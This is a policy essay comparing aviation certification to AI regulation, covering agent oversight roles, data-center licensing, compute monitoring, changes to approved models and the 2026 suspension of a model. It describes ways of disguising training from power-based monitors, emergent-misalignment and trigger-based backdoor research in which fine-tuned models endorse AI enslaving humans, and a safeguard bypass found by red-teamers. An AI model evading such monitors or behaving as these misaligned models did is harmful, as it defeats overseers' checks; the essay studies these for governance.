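The Act gives up some of the deterrent effect of punishing a bad driver, since a large company may treat fines as a cost of business. To compensate, it makes hiding or misstating important safety information a crime for which both the company and its senior managers can be prosecuted. A 2018 law generally makes the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money later from whoever was at fault, so a person injured by a self-driving car doesn't have to work out whether the sensor supplier or the software company made the mistake.

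### The roles at the bank

The British and proposed American rules can be combined into a set of roles for the refund agent.

| Role in transport law | Main duty | Who would have it at the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized self-driving entity | Answer for how the machine behaves and keep it safe | The bank, which built the agent, or the software company if the bank bought a finished one |
| Licensed operator | Oversee the service when no user is in charge | The bank |
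| Operations supervisor | Take overall responsibility for safe operations | A named bank executive |
| Flight coordinator | Watch the system and step in when necessary | The employee, when she reads flagged conversations |
| User-in-charge | Take over after fair warning | The employee, when the agent asks her to decide on a refund above $200 |
| Passenger | None for the driving | The customer |

The model's developer would supply the bank and hold its own design approval for the weights. If the agent pays the fraudster $5,000 because the model is too easily persuaded, the bank should answer for the loss first and then make a claim against the developer. The regulator would also need to examine the developer's approval, because other deployers rely on the same model. If the agent pays because the bank never enforced its $200 limit, the bank alone is at fault. The employee should not lose a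 license in either case, because she never saw the payment.

Responsibility is harder to assign if she clicked "approve". If she had ten minutes, a readable summary and a clear fraud warning, she should be accountable for ignoring the warning. If she had forty other requests waiting, the bank hadn't given her the fair warning that British law would require for a user-in-charge. The bank should also decide what the agent does if she doesn't answer. The agent can simply leave the refund unpaid, whereas a self-driving car may have to pull over.

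## Data centers: which aviation role they could fill

Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required compute providers to hold a license. The transport rules that replace a pilot or driver divide the duties among companies, but none of those roles belongs to a compute provider. The FAA certificates factories, airports and repair stations, and any of the three could serve as a pattern for the compute provider's license. Each resembles part of what a data center does, but training a model and serving one differ enough that they may need separate certificates.

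### Factory, airport or repair station?

A factory's production certificate covers its quality system for duplicating an approved design. A data center that serves a model also makes duplicates when it loads the approved weights onto hundreds of servers. It most resembles a factory when its operator also chooses the inference software and numerical precision. The resemblance is weak when the operator only rents out machines, because the customer then installs and configures the software.

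Training is less like manufacturing because it creates a new design instead of copying an approved one, and the developer's engineers direct the work. A data center rented for training is more like a wind tunnel that an aircraft manufacturer rents while developing a jet, and running a wind tunnel doesn't require a production certificate.

Under Part 139 of the FAA's rules, an airport generally needs a certificate if it handles scheduled flights by aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, or unscheduled flights by aircraft with more than 30. Its operator must maintain the runways, lights and signs, keep wildlife away, inspect the airfield daily and have enough firefighting equipment for the aircraft that use it. If part of the airfield becomes unsafe, the operator must keep airlines off that part. The operator doesn't have to check aircraft designs or pilots' skills.

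A data center provides its customers with power, cooling, network connections and physical protection, whether they train or serve models. A regulator could inspect all of these without learning what any customer was working on, so the airport is the best match for a company that only rents out machines. But the theft of weights is a central risk at a data center, while Part 139 is mostly about preventing accidents, and the Transportation Security Administration regulates airport security under separate rules. A data center can also cut the power to a model at any time, unlike an airport, which can't stop a jet that has taken off.

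Part 145 covers repair stations. The certificate lists the kinds of work a station may do, and the station must have suitable premises, tools, trained staff and a quality control system. After a repair, the station can approve the aircraft or part for return to service. It must keep its repair records for at least two years and tell the FAA about any serious defect within 96 hours of finding it.

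Like mechanics at an aircraft repair station, data center technicians replace broken parts and restore service after a fault. A regulator could require a test before repaired servers handle public requests again. During training, though, a broken chip is more likely to delay the developer than to hurt anyone. The comparison fails for software updates, because a repair station returns a jet to its approved condition, while an update may deliberately change how a model runs.

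A company that rents out machines should probably hold something like an airport certificate, with much stricter security requirements. If it also controls the serving software, it should need a production approval too. A regulator would have to be careful about suspending either one, because closing a whole data center would cut off many customers who had done nothing wrong. The regulator could borrow from Part 139 and close only the unsafe part.

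### What a compute provider can see

Microsoft also wanted data centers to help enforce the license for models, but their ability to do so depends on what their operators know. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare compute providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. They argue that providers could likewise identify large customers, keep records of their computing, check what these customers declare and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance.

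| Information | What the provider can learn | How a customer might avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who is renting the machines | Use false details or a front company |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Divide the work among several providers |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or serving | Disguise the pattern, usually at some cost in speed |
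| Code, data and weights | What the model is learning or doing | The provider normally can't inspect these |

A provider can roughly calculate how much computation a customer could have done from the number of chips and the rental period. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The developer could do at most 30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 million, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real training runs below the chips' maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the total would be about 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The provider still wouldn't know whether the customer had trained one large model or a hundred small ones.

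Patterns of power use and network traffic help distinguish training from serving. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months, though their power use can drop almost to idle within seconds and recover as quickly. Serving follows users' requests, so its power use varies more randomly. Heim and colleagues add that chips in a training run exchange data with one another in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet.

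One classifier used the behavior of chips to tell different types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The classifier's test data also came from more standardized work than a commercial data center handles.

Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about purpose. Training a model to teach chemistry and training one to design poisons could use the same chips in the same way for the same three months. When the bank's agent is running, its computation looks much the same whether it is sending a $5,000 refund to a fraudster or answering a question about a balance. A cloud company can know more if it offers the model as a finished service, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, because customers' requests then pass through its own software. Its contracts and privacy law may still limit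 what its staff can read.

These limits also affect enforcement. A provider can easily close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues found that it could not identify and stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Checking what customers declare

A regulator could ask customers to declare their work and then look for evidence that they lied. *Governing Through the Cloud* left open how well this would work against a customer trying to hide something, and researchers have since begun to test it.

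Some methods use measurements that reveal nothing about the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a classifier using similar readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. The readings also come from hardware that the operator controls.

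A meter on the power cable avoids that problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current drawn by one chip during idle periods and permitted serving, then looked for anything different. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among normal serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but a regulator watching 10,000 chips separately at the same rate would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor could also fail without anyone noticing if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording normal work.

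Metering the whole building would be cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rhythm of training, in which the chips alternate between calculating and sharing their results about once a second. When the operator didn't try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing.

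Those detection rates come from simulated power data, so someone needs to repeat the test at a real data center. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

Serving is easier to check directly, because a regulator can repeat a small part of the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to reproduce a model's recorded calculations exactly. If an operator has falsified 1% of its records, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data center. But this method can only test work the operator has declared.

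*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes finding undeclared work with a device that would record a hash of all data entering and leaving the data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The device is still only a design.

Customers might eventually be able to prove facts about their work without revealing secrets. The most promising method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area and provides evidence of what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the method still needs research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips.

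Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining chip features, network recorders and power meters with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They say operators will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs could start much sooner, though their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company. For now, a data center license should rely mainly on customer checks, billing records and inspections, with meters as a supplement.

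### Export authorizations for data centers

Governments have already tried to decide which data centers may have advanced chips and whom they may serve, though for export control rather than model safety. In a 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Donald Trump revoked the order a year later.

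In October 2024, the department opened its validated end-user program to data centers. A foreign data center that passed the review could receive advanced US chips without a separate license for each shipment. The applicant had to describe its customers and security, and allow visits by US officials. The review was fairly close to a facility certificate, since officials approved a company's premises and procedures in advance.

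The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the program into universal and national status. Universal status would let companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries build data centers in most of the world, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied and partner countries. National status covered specified places and amounts of computing. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that separate companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage the network security and use the computing power. An AI regulator would also have to work out which company does what before deciding who should hold a data center license.

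With approval for national status, a company from a country such as India or Poland could get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have applied, according to Kharon. The law firm Pillsbury later warned that the announcement had not legally repealed it. A new rule formally repealed the old one on November 19, 2026, and also abolished the validated end-user authorization for data centers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

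Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the facility will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the combined computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

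The license requirement can also apply to chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center that starts providing restricted companies with computing above the limit must get authorization, even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that data centers already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license.

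The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department previously said export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

A regulator concerned with model safety could reuse the customer checks but not the test for who needs a license. Under the new rule, a data center in Europe might need a license to train a harmless translation model for a Chinese company. The rule would not apply if an American developer used a data center in Iowa to train a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon.

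### Developers that own their data centers

Checks on customers work only if the provider and the customer are different companies. Some large developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company uses its own data centers, so that it can't escape them by saying it has no customer.

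That closes the legal gap, but the regulator would still depend on the developer's records. The size of each job would also be a poor clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an operator with only one customer can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent.

An AI regulator would need the powers that the FAA has over manufacturers that inspect their own jets, such as audits and fines. It should also have its own meter at a developer's own data center. At a rented data center, it could rely more on the provider's records, because the provider has less reason to hide a customer's violation.

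### Training spread across several sites

A developer could also split one training run among several data centers. In the earlier example, it could rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers instead of 30,000 from one. Each provider would calculate a maximum of about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid having it reported.

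Training a model across distant data centers is harder than training it in one place, but possible. Chips in a normal training run must share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their progress. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents.

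That model was far from the frontier. It learned from about a trillion pieces of text. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece gives 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 1/1,700 of 10<sup>26</sup>. Still, a large developer with several well-connected data centers would find this easier than a startup using scattered machines.

Providers could report large customers to one regulator, which would add up each customer's computing across providers. The new export rule does something similar. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), its limit applies to the combined computing of linked data centers, including those that share resources or balance work between them. An AI rule should also combine what one developer rents from unrelated providers, and the regulator would need to know which companies have the same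 owner. Hidden data centers would remain a problem because they would send no reports. Baker and colleagues treat finding them as a separate task from checking known ones.

### A trillion parameters in one server

Serving is much harder to confine to licensed buildings. Brad Smith acknowledged in 2023 that it doesn't need the same highly specialized infrastructure as training. If the bank's model has one trillion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits, its weights take up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB). A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, 640 GB in all, so the model fits in one server with 140 GB left for software and conversations.

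| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips needed | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts at full power, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. It could run in an ordinary office building with good cooling. If the model used all its weights for every piece of text, eight H100 chips could read the weights from memory about 50 times a second, so the server could produce text faster than anyone can read it.

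The same server would take about 1,000 years to train a frontier model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. A license for large data centers could therefore cover nearly all frontier training, at least until developers find methods that need much less computation. It could also cover popular chatbots, which need thousands of chips to answer millions of people.

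But some dangerous uses, such as getting help to make a biological weapon or running a stolen model, need only one user. Eight chips are about 1% of the new export rule's limit. If a regulator lowered the size threshold for licenses to cover single servers, it would also have to license universities, hospitals and small companies that use the same machines for harmless work.

Airport certification has a size threshold too. Only about 520 of the roughly 5,000 public airports in the United States have a Part 139 certificate. The rest can still handle small aircraft, and the FAA accepts this partly because the aircraft and pilots are certified separately. An AI regulator could also leave small servers unlicensed if other rules covered what ran on them. If the bank moved its refund agent to a server in its own basement, the bank's operator certificate and the model's approval could still apply,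 but neither would stop someone who had stolen the weights from running them on such a server.

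## Modifying, correcting and grounding an approved model

If a regulator approved the bank's refund agent, the bank and the developer would soon want to change it. The bank might fine-tune the model on old transcripts, and the developer might release a better version. Someone might also discover a dangerous fault in the model after thousands of deployers relied on it. The FAA has procedures for approving changes, collecting defect reports and ordering owners to fix or ground their aircraft. The US government had no such procedures for AI in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5.

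### Minor, major and significant changes

Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to an aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A new carpet pattern in the same material would be minor, and a longer wing would be major.

The FAA can let a company approve minor changes by an agreed method before the company submits any data. For a major change, the applicant must submit the data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a new application.

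If a major change doesn't amount to a new design, Section 21.113 lets the original manufacturer either amend its type certificate or apply for a supplemental one. Anyone else needs a supplemental certificate. Israel Aerospace Industries, for example, holds supplemental certificates for turning Boeing passenger jets into freighters. A supplemental certificate combines the original type certificate with the FAA's approval of the change, so the applicant doesn't have to prove again that the unchanged parts are safe.

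Under section 21.101, a change to an approved design and the areas it affects must normally meet the rules in force on the day of the application, which may be much stricter than those the original design had to meet. The applicant can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or that meeting the new rule would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

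The FAA adopted this approach in 2000. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more modified versions of old ones. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title added that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft. The FAA therefore has to judge each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

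Regulators can still make mistakes under this rule. The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and, fifty years later, approved the 737 MAX by amending the same certificate. It let Boeing keep an older system for alerting the crew to faults because it judged that meeting the modern standard would be impractical. Boeing also added a flight-control function because the new engines changed how the jet handled, and that function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that the FAA evaluate every change for its effects on the whole aircraft.

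### Sorting changes to an AI agent

The aviation categories fit most changes to the bank's agent reasonably well.

| Change | Closest aviation category | Who would apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank rewrites the agent's greeting | Minor change | Nobody, if the bank follows an agreed procedure |
| The bank lets the agent transfer money between accounts | Major change | The bank |
| The bank has the model fine-tuned on its transcripts | Major change, under a supplemental type certificate | The bank, or the firm that does the fine-tuning |
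| The developer improves the existing model | Major change, under an amended type certificate | The developer |
| The developer trains a successor from scratch | New type certificate | The developer |

Changes to an agent's instructions are the hardest to classify. A new greeting is harmless, but a sentence telling the agent to give customers the benefit of the doubt could make the agent much easier to defraud. The regulator should therefore classify a new instruction by how it affects the agent's behavior, as the FAA classifies a new part by how it affects the aircraft. It should also apply the FAA's rule about accumulated changes, since 30 small edits might together make a cautious agent careless.

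The test about assumptions would also be useful. Suppose the regulator approved the agent on the understanding that an employee reviews every refund above $200. If the bank then replaced the employee with a second AI model, the agent would be unchanged, but the reason for approving it would no longer hold.

A supplemental type certificate would suit a fine-tuning firm with many customers, since one approval could cover them all. But in aviation, this certificate relies on engineers being able to tell which parts of the aircraft a change affects. When a company cuts a cargo door in a fuselage, its engineers can calculate how the loads will move through the surrounding structure, and they have good reason not to recheck the landing lights. Fine-tuning changes numbers that the model may use for every task, so the firm may be unable to tell in advance whether training on refund transcripts will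 change the model's answers about chemistry.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The European Union has tried to settle part of this question with a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the compute used for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

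Suppose the bank's model has one trillion parameters and the developer used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Anyone who used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to modify it would become a provider. The bank fine-tunes the model on 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The bank would need about 1.7 billion such transcripts to exceed the threshold.

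If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document its own changes, but doesn't take over the developer's duties for earlier work on the model. The Commission expected few modifiers to exceed it at first.

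This is a sensible rule for deciding who must file documents about a general-purpose model. A company can do the calculation before it starts, and thousands of small businesses can fine-tune a model without becoming regulated developers. The rule is much less useful for judging whether the model still behaves as it did when somebody last tested it.

### A small change with broad effects

The best evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Betley, Tan and colleagues first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained no hostile opinions or discussion of ethics.

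The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested something dangerous to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6%.

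Training on 6,000 examples of secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. Models trained on only 500 different insecure examples were much less misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also produced the effect, though less often, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba trained the model on at least 5.5 trillion pieces of text. If each of the 6,000 fine-tuning examples had 500 pieces, the fine-tuning used 3 million, about one for every 1.8 million in the original training. Compute grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so the fine-tuning used about 600,000 times too little compute to count under the Commission's criterion.

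Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The original work, as published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported a highest rate of about 50%.

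The size of the effect varies widely. When Craig Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine newer open-weight models in 2025, they gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. The experiments show that fine-tuning on one subject can affect behavior on others even when it takes little compute, and that the amount of compute doesn't indicate when this will happen. They don't show that a bank's ordinary transcripts will make its agent hostile.

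Repairs can take just as little compute. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behavior. A rule based on compute would therefore cover neither the damaging change nor the repair.

### Retesting when behavior changes

A regulator could instead require a full review when a change alters the model's behavior enough. The modifier would run a standard set of tests before and after each change to the weights, and a difference larger than an agreed tolerance would trigger the review. The EU's AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose, however little compute it took.

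This is the better trigger, and it would be a small burden for most companies, because a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. The number of questions needed depends on how often the model gives misaligned answers. If 20% of answers are misaligned, 14 questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>14</sup>). At Dickson's rate of 0.68%, it takes about 440.

The choice of questions also matters, because a test of the bank's agent that covered only refunds could have missed everything Betley and colleagues found. In another of their experiments, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed it. A regulator would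 need some questions that modifiers never see, and should also look at the training data, where 6,000 examples of sabotaged code would be fairly easy to notice.

Compute could keep a smaller role as a backstop. If a developer has used a third of the original compute to make a new version, the model has probably changed enough to justify a full review, regardless of the quick test results.

### Defect reports and airworthiness directives

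Some faults will get past any review. Section 21.3 of the aviation rules requires the holder of a type certificate or supplemental type certificate to report failures and defects that have caused certain dangerous events, including fires, brake failures and significant structural damage. The holder has 24 hours to report, compared with the 15 days that Anthropic proposed and California allows for most AI incidents. But the 24 hours begin only when the company has determined that the event occurred, which gives it some reason to delay that determination.

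To issue an airworthiness directive under Part 39, the FAA must find that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive can require inspections, repairs or new operating limits. The deadline can be anywhere from several months away to before the next flight. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but it can skip that step in an emergency, as it did when it grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s the day after a door plug blew out of one. An operator commits a separate violation with each flight that breaches a directive, though an owner can propose another way to make the aircraft equally safe.

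If the FAA finds that a design must change, the eCFR also requires the manufacturer, as holder of the type certificate, to submit a correction on request. Once the FAA approves the correction, the manufacturer must make the details available to every operator.

This procedure would have worked well in the case of the fraudster who persuaded the bank's agent to pay 25 refunds of $200. The bank would report the trick to the developer, which would report it to the regulator. The regulator could then issue a directive ordering every deployer using that configuration to cap the total amount each customer can receive in refunds, and to switch off the refund tool until the cap is in place. Meanwhile, the agents could keep answering questions about balances.

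### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

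Amazon took its report to administration officials on the evening of June 11. The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and offered no details of the threat. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

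At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to either version, anywhere in the world. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

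Lutnick relied on two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

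Probably neither power covered the case. Someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, never the weights or the source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The government's best argument is probably that a rival can distill a model by training its own on large numbers of the model's answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct some of the source code from it. Mayer Brown objects that the department had long treated remote access as outside its export powers, and lawyers later made much the same objection to the November rule on data centers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the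 controls a week later.

### How the suspension ended

The department first relaxed the order on June 26 by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted organizations. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both versions, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards. In aviation terms, the developer had submitted a design change and the government had examined it before letting the product return to service.

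According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. He could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition gives Anthropic little idea of what would bring the controls back.

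Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, some of them much weaker, could write the same demonstration. The company had a stake in the outcome, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. An official told Axios that the other models were not comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos.

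The official had a point about the underlying model. Fable and Mythos had the same weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from one of the most capable hacking tools in existence, and any gap in them deserved attention. But the published evidence suggests that this gap exposed nothing unusual. Restricting access by nationality was also a poor approach, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

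An airworthiness directive would have forced the government to state clearly what the unsafe condition was and how to correct it. If the unsafe condition was the ability to write Amazon's demonstration, officials would have had to explain why eight other models could stay on sale. If it was the risk that someone would reach Mythos's full abilities, they would have needed evidence that the technique made this possible. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official gave another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That may be a good reason for delay, but no change to the model could have met that condition.

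### Stopping every service at once

The last user lost access less than five hours after the letter, and nobody had to visit a data center. An airline may need weeks to inspect a fleet, and the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. A developer that hosts its own model can correct all copies almost as quickly as it can withdraw them, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

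A fast withdrawal is also disruptive, like suspending a medical AI system that hundreds of hospitals share. When Anthropic switched off Fable, every service that depended on it lost the model the same evening. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that some companies' software automatically adopts the latest version of a model, so a business might have depended on Fable without deciding to.

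Anthropic's older models remained available, and a deployer could switch to one of them. For the bank, that would be a major change made in a hurry. The older model might be worse at noticing fraud, or use the refund tool differently. A regulator could require deployers of important agents to name a backup model in their operations specifications and test it in advance. The bank should also plan for employees to do the agent's work for a few days. A fault may affect both models, and the backup's servers may be overloaded if all deployers switch at once.

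A narrower order would often avoid the problem. The government could have told Anthropic to block requests to find software vulnerabilities until it had a better classifier. Programmers would have been annoyed, but the hospitals could probably have carried on.

### Third Way's criticism

In August 2026, Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way called the episode "ad hoc governance". His *Check Before Launch* (2026) objects that the order followed a phone call from another company rather than a systematic evaluation, and that the call went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety testing. He asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have produced a similar order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so the public had reason to wonder whether officials were punishing the company.

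In June, Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei's refusal. Senior officials told Politico that month that the order was a last resort. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

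These answers address the government's motives but not Sexton's main complaint, which is that no developer could have known the rule beforehand. Lutnick's word "approve" strengthens the complaint, because no law required Fable to be approved. According to The Straits Times, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested the model before its release and agreed to its deployment. Sexton's comparison with GPT-5.5 is less convincing, because he supports it with the two models' coding, and a model can be good at writing software without being equally good at breaking into it. He also writes that the administration never outlined what had changed, but Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments and the company described its new classifier.

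Sexton wants Congress to require an independent evaluation, which could block release, before any frontier model reaches the public. Decisions would have time limits and be as reversible as possible, and the evaluators would explain them as openly as security allowed. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get new models first. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the evaluations, but he thinks CAISI, whose budget is $15 million, would need at least $100 million a year.

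He finds the leading bill in Congress inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, a private auditor that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. That would give the next emergency order a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's had. But the bill would not require anyone to determine whether a model was safe before its release, and a political appointee would still decide whether to stop it afterward.

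Congress could reduce the second problem by copying the emergency appeal that aviation law gives certificate holders. If Anthropic had been able to appeal on the same deadlines, an independent body would have decided by June 19 whether the emergency was real, eleven days before the controls ended.

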